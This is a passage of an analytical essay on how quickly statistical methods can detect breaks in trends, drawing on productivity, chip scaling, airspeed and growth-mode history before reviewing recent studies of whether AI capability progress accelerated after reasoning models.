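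Bayesian changepoint models begin with a probability that a break occurs in any given month and a range of plausible sizes. They then update the probability of each possible break date, including "no break yet", according to how well it fits the data. Suppose breaks come once in five years on average, or with a 5% chance in a given quarter. Three months after a doubling, the index in the example would be 3.5 points above the old line. An AI model that scores exactly that would raise the probability of a recent doubling from 5% to only 12%. The method gives explicit probabilities, but with so few data they depend heavily on how often the forecaster assumed that trends break.

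### A formula for the delay

A short calculation gives the approximate detection lag for any of these methods. Suppose the old slope is known and the forecaster estimates the new one from the data since the break. After T years with n observations a year, there are nT points spread evenly over the period. If each has noise s, the standard error of the new slope is

√(12 s² / (n T³)).

The cube appears because time helps in two ways, by adding points and by spreading them further apart. A slope change of size d reaches two standard errors when

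T³ = 48 s² / (n d²).

In the example, with n = 8, s = 2.5 points and an old slope of 14 points a year, a doubling changes the slope by 14 points a year and takes about 7 months to detect, while a halving changes it by only 7 points a year and takes about 11 months. In 7 months at double speed, the index gains 8 points more than the old trend predicted, so a forecast based on that trend is already 7 months behind when the test first detects the break.

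Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, derived the same relation for atmospheric measurements, in which the waiting time grows with the two-thirds power of the noise divided by the slope. They added that a change of exactly two standard errors passes the test only half the time, and that a 90% chance of passing requires a change of 3.3 standard errors. Correlation between successive errors also lengthens the wait. In their monthly data, a trend of 5% a decade with noise of 10% takes 16 years to detect when errors are independent, and 23 years when the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5.

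The formula uses only the new line's slope, not its level, so it works even if the level also jumps at the break. A forecaster who is sure there was no jump can require the two lines to meet, which changes the 48 in the formula to 12.

| Assumptions | Lag for a doubling | Lag for a halving |
|---|---|---|
| Lines must meet, two standard errors | 4 months | 7 months |
| Level may jump, two standard errors | 7 months | 11 months |
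| Level may jump, 90% chance of detection | 10 months | 15 months |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.5 between successive errors | 14 months | 22 months |

These figures all assume that the date of the break is known. Searching for the date adds about another fifth, if the ratio of Hansen's critical values is a fair guide.

### The same arithmetic in the temperature record

Global temperature is measured better than AI capability, and climate scientists have recently debated whether its trend has steepened. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, searched four temperature records up to 2023 and found no change of slope after the 1970s. In one record, the best candidate for a recent break was 2012, when the warming rate rose from 0.019°C to 0.029°C a year. That is a 53% increase, but with only 11 years of data after the break,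 the new rate would have had to reach 0.039°C a year to be statistically significant.

They also calculated the smallest detectable change for different dates. If warming sped up in 2010, it would have to be 84% faster than before for a test to detect the change in 2024, 58% faster by 2030 and 39% faster by 2040. If it sped up in 2015, it would have to be 133% faster for a test to detect the change in 2024.

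These figures allow a check on the lag formula. If the lines must meet and the old slope comes from only T₀ years of data, the smallest detectable change is proportional to

(1/T + 1/T₀)^(3/2).

When the constant is set to match the 84%, the formula gives 58% for 2030, 40% for 2040 and 137% for the break in 2015, all close to the published values. It also shows that a short baseline hinders detection as much as a short record after the break. In the AI example, if the earlier slope were estimated from two years of data instead of known exactly, the shortest lag would rise from 4.4 months to 5.3 for a doubling and from 6.9 months to 9.7 for a halving.

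When Beaulieu and colleagues deliberately ignored the correlation between one year's error and the next, they found several breaks after 1970 in the same record, including an acceleration in 2012. They rejected this result because the remaining errors were strongly correlated.

A 2026 study by Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf reached the opposite conclusion after reducing the noise by removing the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun. They then found a significant acceleration with three different methods. Foster told Carbon Brief, in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*, that Beaulieu had used the same statistical method without first removing these effects. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the work generally sound but notes that its tests treat the removal of natural variation as exact. He adds that a trustworthy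 prediction of future warming depends on the physical cause of the acceleration, which the study does not address.

The time needed to detect a break also depends on what a forecaster wants to establish. For the ozone layer, *On detection of turnaround and recovery in trend for ozone* (2002) estimated that scientists could detect a plausible change of trend at middle latitudes in seven or eight years, but that establishing an increase in ozone could take 15 to 25. Similarly, showing that AI progress has stopped may take far more data than showing that it has slowed.

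### How well the data can date a break

To estimate when a break occurred, a program tries every permitted date and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared distances. If the sum has a sharp minimum, the date is well determined. In Hansen's growth example, the minimum was shallow. The estimate was the last quarter of 1980, and one standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. A second method, designed to remain reliable for small breaks, gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, which extends to the end of the series and excludes the estimate. Casini and Perron report that the second method's intervals contain the true date most reliably but can span the whole sample.

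When two fitted lines are required to meet at the break, the estimated date is where they cross, so any error in their heights there causes an error in the date. In the AI example, with three years of data before the slope doubles and one year after, the date is uncertain by about three and a half months either way at two standard errors, or seven months if the slope halves. This calculation assumes no level jump. If there was one, forcing the lines to meet will give the wrong date, however much data arrives later.

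### A simulated acceleration in AI

Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method would detect an acceleration. They simulated models whose true capability rose along a straight line until a known date, such as the start of 2027, and then rose two, four or eight times as fast. The difficulty of the simulated benchmarks kept rising at the old pace. Their example settings had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, and each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one bend, mainly to the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeded a set threshold.

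With moderate noise and all models accelerating, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. An eightfold increase in noise, from half to four times the baseline level, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The lag formula predicts a factor of 4 (8^(2/3)). Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

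In the simulations, the size of the acceleration made only a small difference to detection time, and an eightfold acceleration took slightly longer to detect than a fourfold one. The formula predicts a much larger effect. A fourfold acceleration changes the slope three times as much as a doubling, so it should be detected in less than half the time, and an eightfold one in little more than a quarter of the time. One possible reason for the mismatch is that models soon become too capable for the benchmarks to measure. An eightfold acceleration produces two years' worth of ordinary gains in three months, while the benchmarks get harder at the old pace and the simulation discards scores above 95%.

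A lag of two to three months is also less surprising given Ho and colleagues' example settings, which have 60 models a year and noise equal to about a month of progress. If every model counted, the lag formula would give 2.3 months. The earlier example gave 7 months because it assumed eight frontier models a year and noise equal to about two months of progress. Real monitoring would detect a break as quickly as the simulations only with similarly plentiful and precise data.

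The method detected accelerations quickly, but it also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on artificial data without any acceleration, it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. This is partly because the method compares the ratio of the slopes with a fixed threshold, however uncertain the slopes are, and a slope fitted to a few recent models can easily double by chance. Chance probably also produced some of the early detections in the series that did accelerate. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc, recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation, and suggest that sequential tests might do better.

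### The same method on the historical record

On real data from 2023 onwards, the method found a breakpoint in spring 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and by 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. This was just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set, so it did not count as a detected acceleration. (METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration inside Anthropic would also have fallen below that threshold.) Including the sparser data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the breakpoint to mid-2024.

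The main problem with this result is the false positive rate, not the small gap between 1.95 and 2. If the simulations used the same threshold and resemble the historical data, a ratio this large would appear in more than a third of series with no break. METR's time horizons give the result some support, since their doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75. But the two series cover many of the same models, so they are not independent observations.

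Reasoning models could have caused the break even though the breakpoint falls about five months before the first one, because a fitted line with a single bend can misdate a break that came with a jump in level. Suppose reasoning models raised capability at once by 0.14 units in September 2024, about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on this scale, and steepened the trend from then on. A fit that requires the old and new lines to meet would put the break in April.

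### What an alarm is worth

The value of an alarm depends on how likely an acceleration was beforehand. Let p be that prior probability, and q the method's sensitivity, the chance that it raises an alarm when there really is an acceleration. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an acceleration after an alarm is

p·q / (p·q + (1 − p)·f),

where f is the false positive rate. Ho and colleagues do not report a sensitivity, so the table assumes 90%.

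| False positive rate | Prior of 20% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (best case) | 62% | 87% |
| 38% (average) | 37% | 70% |
| 54% (worst case) | 29% | 63% |

At the average false-alarm rate, someone who gave an acceleration a 20% chance should raise that to 37% after an alarm, which still means there probably was none. Even if the test detected every acceleration, the figure would rise only to 40%, because there would be just as many false alarms.

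Under the same assumption, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. It lowers a prior of 20% to 4% and a prior of 50% to 14%. But the assumed sensitivity of 90% may be far too high for an acceleration close to the threshold. If the rate of progress exactly doubles and the threshold is also a doubling, even precise estimates will fall below the threshold about half the time. With a sensitivity of 50%, an alarm raises the 20% prior only to 25%, and the absence of one lowers it to 17%.

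A second alarm would help if its errors were independent of the first alarm's. If two such alarms, each with 90% sensitivity and a 38% false positive rate, both went off, the probability of a break would rise from a prior of 20% to 58%. Two capability indices built from the same models' scores cannot have independent errors, but records of how quickly researchers inside a company complete their work might have errors independent of such an index.

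## Past growth trends: how late breaks were recognised, and how often they were called too soon

Labour productivity, or output per hour, is one of the most closely studied growth series, yet American economists were late to recognise its two best-known breaks. Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* gives the history as it looked in 2006. Outside farming, US output per hour grew almost 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, and about 3% a year again from 1996.

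### The slowdown of the 1970s

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) collected the estimates that officials published at the time in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*. In 1970 the US president's Council of Economic Advisers put trend growth for the whole economy at 2.8% a year. It lowered the figure to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Officials therefore noticed a change within about a year of the break but took about six years to recognise its full size. Academic economists began to agree that there had been a slowdown only in the late 1970s. According to Kahn and Rich, economists widely believe that the delay led policymakers to set interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

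Noise accounts for most of the delay, and the council's six years were about as fast as the productivity series allowed. Edge and colleagues note that the standard deviation of annual productivity growth is about as large as the shifts. If the old rate is known and each year's error is independent, the standard error of average growth over T years is the standard deviation divided by √T. A shift of one standard deviation then reaches two standard errors after four years, but a 90% chance of detecting it requires 3.3 standard errors, which takes 11 years.

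Edge and colleagues also found that a simple rule reproduces the forecasters' behaviour closely. Each year the forecaster moves the estimated trend g part of the way towards the latest growth rate:

new g = old g + λ · (latest growth − old g).

The weight λ should be larger if real shifts are common and smaller if the series is noisy. With the main value of 0.115, half of a permanent shift enters the estimate after a little under six years. With 0.22 it takes about three years, and with 0.08 more than eight. The data only weakly constrain λ. One of the cited studies gives a 90% interval that includes zero, the correct weight for a trend that never changes.

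Agreeing on a date took even longer. Norsworthy, Harper and Kunze (1979), who were still examining whether and when productivity had slowed, cite William Nordhaus's "The Recent Productivity Slowdown", published in 1972, a year before the break as economists now date it. Weisskopf, Bowles and Gordon (1983) put the start in the mid-1960s and argued against the two usual explanations, the oil-price shock and slower investment, because neither took effect until 1973 or 1974. Another paper, *The US Productivity Slowdown*, blamed "statistical myopia". After its corrections to the data, productivity had grown equally fast in 1965–1973 and 1973–1978. Ten years after the break, economists still needed to agree on the date before they could settle the cause, and the date depended on how they adjusted the figures.

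Better statistics helped only somewhat. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (Baek, 2018) applied the standard dating method to growth in US output. The method put the break in the 1970s, in 1952 or in 2000, depending on the sample. When a break is small compared with the noise, this method tends to choose a date near the start or end of the data, wherever the true break lies, because the average of a few observations can easily differ by chance from the average of the rest. Baek's alternative gives less weight to dates near the ends and finds a break in the early 1970s. That weighting amounts to assuming that breaks near the ends are unlikely, which is reasonable for a historian but unhelpful to anyone asking whether a trend has just broken.

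### The revival of the 1990s

Late in 1995 Andrew Filardo, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, examined whether productivity growth had sped up. His paper *Has the Productivity Trend Steepened in the 1990s?* reports that standard tests found breaks at the end of 1972, the start of 1982 and the end of 1990, with trend growth rising from 1.0% to 1.7% at the last of these. But productivity usually grows quickly after a recession, and there had just been one. When Filardo allowed for this, the latest break was still significant at the 5% level but not at 1%, and it depended on the three most recent quarters of data.

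The official figures were also known to overstate output growth, because they valued computers at 1987 prices while computer prices were falling by about 14% a year. The evidence for a break almost disappeared in the corrected data, and Filardo concluded that the trend had not steepened.

Economists now date the revival to about 1995 or 1996, and the accepted history contains no break in 1990, so Filardo was probably right about the data he had. But his conclusion failed as a forecast almost immediately.

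Official forecasts barely changed for several years. The Congressional Budget Office expected long-run productivity growth of 1.3% in early 1995 and 1.2% in early 1997. It raised its estimate to 1.8% in 1999 and 2.7% in 2001, then cut it to 2.2% after a recession. Robert Gordon, a leading sceptic, raised his own estimate from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.5% in 2003. In 2000 he had attributed about half of the acceleration to the business cycle and argued that much of the rest was confined to the information technology industry. Hansen's 2001 study applied the newer break tests only to durable goods manufacturing, so it could date a break in that sector but could not show whether the gains had spread to others, which was the question in dispute.

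The revival in productivity growth became convincing only after several more years of fast growth and evidence that industries that bought computers, but didn't make them, had also become more productive. Even then, Edge and colleagues reported a p-value of about 10% from a test for a single break in nonfarm productivity between 1948 and 2003. Such a test can miss a slowdown followed by a revival.

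Economists might have recognised the revival sooner with additional data. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, found that productivity figures alone did not give enough evidence of a regime change. They added wages and consumer spending, which should grow in line with productivity in the long run but fluctuate differently in the short run. Using only the figures available at the time, their model would have detected the revival within two years.

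But they designed the model after the event, and it did less well on the next break. From mid-2005 it gave signs of a return to slow growth because wage growth had weakened. Government statisticians then revised wages upwards, the signs faded, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich withdrew the warning and reported that the trend remained strong. Economists have since dated a new slowdown from about 2004, as in the title of *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?*, so the 2005 warning now looks correct.

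### Dennard scaling, a limit known 30 years ahead

In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard described the effect of shrinking transistors and reducing their voltage together. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C · V² · f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the switching frequency. Dividing a transistor's dimensions and voltage by k also divides C by k and allows f to rise by a factor of k, so the power per transistor falls by a factor of k². Since k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the chip becomes faster without running hotter. If the voltage stays fixed while the frequency still rises, power per transistor no longer falls, and each 30% reduction in length and width doubles the power per unit of area.

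Designers could not keep lowering the voltage indefinitely. A transistor is supposed to be off below a certain threshold voltage, but some current still leaks through, and the leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the threshold. The rate of growth depends on temperature, which does not fall as transistors get smaller. Even in an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten.

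*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, described how this limit had taken effect. From 1994, supply voltage had fallen in step with transistor size, but starting with the 130-nanometre generation in the early 2000s, it fell slowly if at all. Power had become the main problem in chip design. The chip company Rambus reports a consensus that Dennard scaling broke down between 2005 and 2007, so engineers had explained the break in print by the start of that period.

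Dennard had noted the voltage limit in his original paper, so engineers knew about 30 years ahead what would go wrong, but not when. Someone who watched only the voltage would have called the break far too early, because it stayed at five volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. Chips kept improving during that time because manufacturers had switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that used about a tenth as much power as its predecessor. When voltage scaling did end, the break was not visible in Moore's law, because the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years.

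### Airspeed, where the break was a silence

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how engineers raised the world airspeed record by improving each type of engine until it reached its limits, then replacing it with a better one. This pattern ended with the SR-71, an American spy plane whose engines worked partly as ramjets at high speed. It set a record of about 3,530 km/h in July 1976, which still stands.

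Alexander attributes the end of the trend to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better. Faster technology already existed. The X-15, an experimental rocket plane, had flown twice as fast in 1967, but it did not compete for the same record because a bomber had to carry it into the air.

It is hard to say when anyone could have recognised this break, because a series of records gains a point only when somebody beats the old one. If records fall at random, about once every three years on average, a nine-year gap has a 5% chance of occurring without any change in the trend. A statistician using a 5% threshold would therefore have had to wait until 1985. Alexander suggests that a good engineer could have calculated the limit of ramjets and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for their successor. That may be true, but the decisive facts are easier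 to identify 50 years later.

### Plateaus that did not arrive

Alexander also collects errors in the opposite direction. For example, successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report, showed solar installations levelling off near their latest value, while actual installations kept growing. If annual installations grow by 26% a year, they double in three years, so a forecast that holds them constant is too low by half after three years and by three quarters after six.

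The agency has a partial defence, because it bases its main scenario on governments' stated policies and does not present the result as a prediction. But solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, and cheaper panels led to more ambitious policies. The scenario held policy fixed, so it left out part of what drove the growth.

The other case is the United Nations' projections of fertility in countries where birth rates are falling. The UN repeatedly projected that the decline would soon slow, but each time the decline continued at its old pace. The UN had a reason to expect a slowdown, because very low fertility had partly recovered in some European countries. Alexander thinks the decline may have ended recently in South Korea, while birth rates in Chile and Colombia are still falling.

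Counting each failed projection separately overstates the evidence against predicting plateaus. Successive editions came from the same organisations and shared many assumptions, so ten wrong editions are closer to one repeated mistake than to ten independent ones.

### Hanson's attempt to date the next change

The economist Robin Hanson (not the Bruce Hansen of the break tests) tried to predict a regime change from the spacing of earlier ones. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes 54 estimates of the size of the world economy over two million years as a succession of growth modes, each with a constant doubling time. In his preferred model, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and is moving towards a doubling time of 6.3 years under industry.

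Hanson then assumed that each mode multiplies the economy by a broadly similar amount before a faster one takes over. The economy doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. It had already doubled more than 9.2 times under industry by 2000, so the two earlier modes implied dates of 1976 and 1996 for the next transition, both already past. He also used the growth of animal brains before humans existed, which went through about 16 doublings and gave a date of 2072. When he counted only the doublings of the dominant mode itself, he got 2067, 2075 and 2120. A different model with four modes gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162, so the candidate dates span two centuries.

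So wide a range is what one should expect from so few transitions. Suppose, as Hanson did, that the lengths of the modes (in doublings) are independent draws from one distribution. With n completed modes, the next length is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls between the shortest and the longest so far is

(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With two completed modes, the chance that the next mode's length falls between the shortest and longest so far is one in three. With three, it is one in two. Raising the chance to 90% would require 19 completed modes. By Hanson's first count, industry has already outlasted hunting and farming, so their lengths set no upper limit on how long it will last.

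Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900. The four-mode model predicted that the economy would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model, which fitted the whole record slightly better, predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the new doubling time was almost unchanged. Hanson concluded that timing estimates seem less reliable than growth-rate estimates.

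His forecast also changed between versions. In June 1998, his message *Long-Run Growth Trends* suggested a transition within about 50 years, to a doubling time of between one month and four years. By May 2000 he expected it within a century, with a doubling time measured in weeks. A reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction. The objection is fair about the date, but correctly predicting a doubling time of weeks would still be remarkable.

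It is not even clear that the record contains separate modes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous acceleration could also have produced it. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models that possibility with an equation whose core is

growth rate = s · yᴮ,

where y is the size of the economy, s a constant and B the strength of the feedback from size to growth. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%. On this view the agricultural and industrial revolutions are gentle waves on a single curve, and there may be no earlier breaks from which to calculate an average spacing.

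Growth of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date. When Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same equation to world population in 1960, it gave an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Population growth had accelerated for most of recorded history, but it began to slow within about a decade of their forecast. Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for an infinite world economy, and a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that this never happens. Roodman does not take either number literally. The probability assumes that the equation will continue to hold, which is in doubt. Income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820 rather than accelerating.

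### When knowing the mechanism helped

Chip engineers recognised their break quickly because they knew that leakage would stop the trend and could measure it separately. It was rising from one generation to the next, and they could calculate how much a further reduction in voltage would add to it. Economists studying productivity in the 1970s had only a noisy series and several possible causes, which they were still disputing a decade later.

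A plausible mechanism is not much use without a reliable estimate of its size. In 1995 many economists argued that computers would raise productivity growth. Filardo rejected the argument because computers made up only about 2% of the capital stock, which seemed too little to matter. The UN had reason to expect fertility to level off, because it had tended to do so in other countries, but had no measurable threshold to show when the decline was about to end. For solar power, considering the mechanism would have favoured a forecast of continued growth, because costs were still falling.

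Even a well-understood limit can lead forecasters to predict a break too early, because people look for ways around it. The switch to CMOS postponed the power problem by more than a decade. A forecast based on a limit therefore needs an estimate of how soon someone will find a substitute and whether anyone will pay for it, which was the deciding factor for airspeed.

### Why famous cases are not a fair sample

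These cases don't show how often trends break or how often forecasters are wrong about them. People remember breaks that were large and lasting, and mistaken forecasts that were repeated and make a striking chart. Alexander's examples of error are all plateaus predicted too early, because his essay is about that mistake. A critic of extrapolation could begin an opposing list with von Foerster's population forecast. Both lists would leave out the many correctly predicted slowdowns that nobody wrote essays about.

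An invented example shows how such lists can mislead. Suppose that 10 of 100 trends break within a decade, and that forecasters announce breaks in 30 of the 100, including 8 of the 10 that do break. There are then 22 false alarms and only 2 missed breaks, so critics could list many failed predictions of a break. Only the full count shows that the forecasters are useful, because 27% of the trends with an announced break do break, compared with 10% of all trends and 3% of those without an announcement.

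To obtain such a count, a researcher would have to choose the series before knowing what happened to them, for example by taking every trend in an old statistical yearbook, and then record every published forecast for them. Historical detection lags would still be biased towards short ones, because the sample would leave out every break that nobody has noticed yet.

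## Statistical studies of AI capability trends since 2023

Researchers now have more than three years of closely spaced scores for frontier AI models, enough to test whether progress sped up in 2024. The most thorough test so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It compares eight possible curves on four measures of capability and ranks the curves by how well they predict the scores of later models.

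### Eight curves on four measures

The first two measures are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from question-by-question results on several mathematics tests, and the fourth from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted each measure with the following curves, where t is time in years and the other letters are constants to estimate.

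| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two straight lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can jump, change slope or both |
| Line with at most one bend | BIC decides whether to include the bend | Changes once, at a fitted date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by a fixed amount each year |
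| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | Rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·eᶜᵗ | Moves towards a fixed percentage rise each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

A flexible curve usually fits past data better than a simple one, even when it predicts worse. Epoch AI therefore used expanding-window cross-validation to compare how well curves predicted later data. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, predicted the later scores and recorded the typical error. They then added the next observation and repeated this until the data ran out. They measured errors at five distances, from the next model to a year ahead, and chose six months as the main one before seeing the results.

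Epoch AI also checked whether the ranking depended on any single model. It left out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data in the daily versions of each series. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials, so in a series of 20 models or fewer, beating it once is enough. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

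Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On all three, a pair of straight lines fit best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and then a slope two to three times as steep as that for other models. The result held whether the researchers used only record-setting models, all the main numbered releases from three developers, or daily values, which prevent frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

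WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that developers have not emphasised in recent reinforcement learning. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. With the noise and release rate assumed in the earlier detection example, a year of data before the break and 19 months after it would not quite be enough to detect a doubling from 6 points a year. The result is therefore weak evidence that progress on WeirdML stayed constant.

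The three positive results share many models, and all concentrate on programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to check.

Cross-validation also relied on little data. The period from June 2024 to April 2026 contains fewer than four separate six-month stretches, so most of the forecasts were tested against overlapping sets of models. The curve that performed best also requires hindsight, because it fits a second line to reasoning models. There were none until September 2024, and a forecaster in 2023 had no reason to put them in a separate category.

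### One past, several futures

Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate, because on each measure several other accelerating curves predicted about as well as the winner. An example shows why. Suppose the ECI was rising by 6 points a year at the start of 2024 and by 14 a year in August 2025, when it stood at 150. Four of the curves can match those two slopes exactly, and they then give these values:

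| Curve | April 2026 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two straight lines | 160 | 170 | 184 |
| Quadratic | 161 | 175 | 199 |
| Exponential | 162 | 180 | 219 |
| Hyperbolic | 163 | 188 | 324 |

In April 2026, when the study appeared, the four curves were three points apart. Individual frontier models vary by more than that, so the data could not distinguish the curves. By the end of 2027 the exponential is 35 points above the straight line, and in August 2028 the hyperbola reaches infinity.

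The choice of curve also determines what a forecaster should watch for. If the two-line curve is right, the 2024 speed-up was a single event, and another speed-up would need a new cause, such as a new training method. On the other three curves, progress keeps accelerating without a new cause. The two-line curve's narrow lead in a six-month forecasting contest is weak evidence about which curve is right over three years.

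### How much of the break was a jump

Epoch AI updated the comparison with data from 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year on the ECI since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for the best non-reasoning models between March 2023 and February 2025. On the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

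The jump is better established than the change of slope, because the old slope depends heavily on one model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that it led the index for roughly a year, far longer than any model since. So the frontier has only one point for all of 2023. Claude 3 Opus, which overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points higher.

A line fitted to Epoch AI's ten record-setting non-reasoning models rises 6.4 points a year. Excluding GPT-4 raises that slope to 10.8 points a year, so the slope after September 2024 is only 1.3 times the earlier one instead of 2.2 times. The jump in September 2024 barely changes, at 4.9 points.

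GPT-4 was the best model of its time, and there is no good reason to discard it, but the calculation shows that the size of the acceleration depends on how one explains 2023. If GPT-4 was unusually far ahead and the rest of the industry spent a year catching up, the underlying pace may have been close to 11 points a year before reasoning models arrived. If GPT-4 was an ordinary point on a slower trend, the pace more than doubled. Epoch AI's April study included one earlier model, GPT-3.5 from March 2022, to help choose between these explanations, but the September update starts in 2023.

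The comparison also cannot isolate reasoning as the cause. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time as they taught models to reason at length. The September update also treats every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so it has no data on whether progress in non-reasoning models would have sped up after that date too.

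### METR's doubling times and the choice of start date

METR's series goes back to 2019, which should help establish the earlier pace. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the trend with its revised set of tasks. The table gives doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Fit starts in | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6-fold |
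| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

With either set of tasks, a later start gives a faster trend. The formula for the slope of a fitted line helps to explain this:

slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)².

Here tᵢ is a model's release date, yᵢ is the logarithm of its time horizon, and t̄ and ȳ are their averages. A model's influence grows with its distance from the average date, so the oldest and newest models largely determine the slope. Moving the start date later removes the oldest models, so others have more influence.

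The time horizon grew in three stages. It doubled every 222 days between GPT-2, at two seconds, and GPT-4 in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. It then barely changed until November 2023, when an updated GPT-4 reached 3.6 minutes. Over the next two years it doubled every 116 days, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5. A trend fitted to data from 2019 onward averages all three stages, one starting in 2023 includes the flat stretch, and one starting in 2024 leaves it out.

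Any start date for the trend line involves an assumption about whether progress sped up in 2024. If it did, a line that begins in 2019 understates the current pace, and if it did not, a line that begins in 2024 is based on a short run of good results. METR gives no uncertainty interval for either estimate that starts in 2024.

The published intervals do not settle whether the trend changed in 2023. With the original tasks, the interval for the period since 2023 included the long-run figure of 196 days. With the revised tasks, the interval excludes that figure, partly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5. Neither interval shows whether 2023 was the right year to start.

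Forecasters then build the choice of start date into other models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. One of the two conditions for this is that a measure of returns from growing capability exceeds 1. Tadepalli uses the 131-day doubling time, reasoning that it better covers the period in which AI has contributed to research, and gets 3.45. A 196-day doubling time would give about 2.3, which still meets the condition, so the start date matters much less here than it does for forecasting an arrival date.

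### A logistic curve through the same data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Ge and colleagues took 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is the time horizon, d the release date, γ the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and timing of growth. The curve's turning point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. Kwa and colleagues had found a turning point far in the future when they tried a logistic curve.

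METR originally estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July. The fitted logistic curve has its inflection point between these two values. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so the fitted ceiling is between three and four hours.

Ge and colleagues obtained this result by minimising squared errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR minimises squared errors in its logarithm. Suppose a curve misses two models by 10% each. The error is 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 and 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a time horizon of 173 minutes. After squaring, the second error counts about 27 million times as much as the first, but the two count equally if the errors are measured in logarithms.

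The logistic curve therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. A curve with this turning point that passes near the 2025 models puts GPT-4's time horizon at less than a minute, whereas METR measured about five. That estimate is too low by a factor of five or more, but it adds very little to the fitting error measured in raw minutes.

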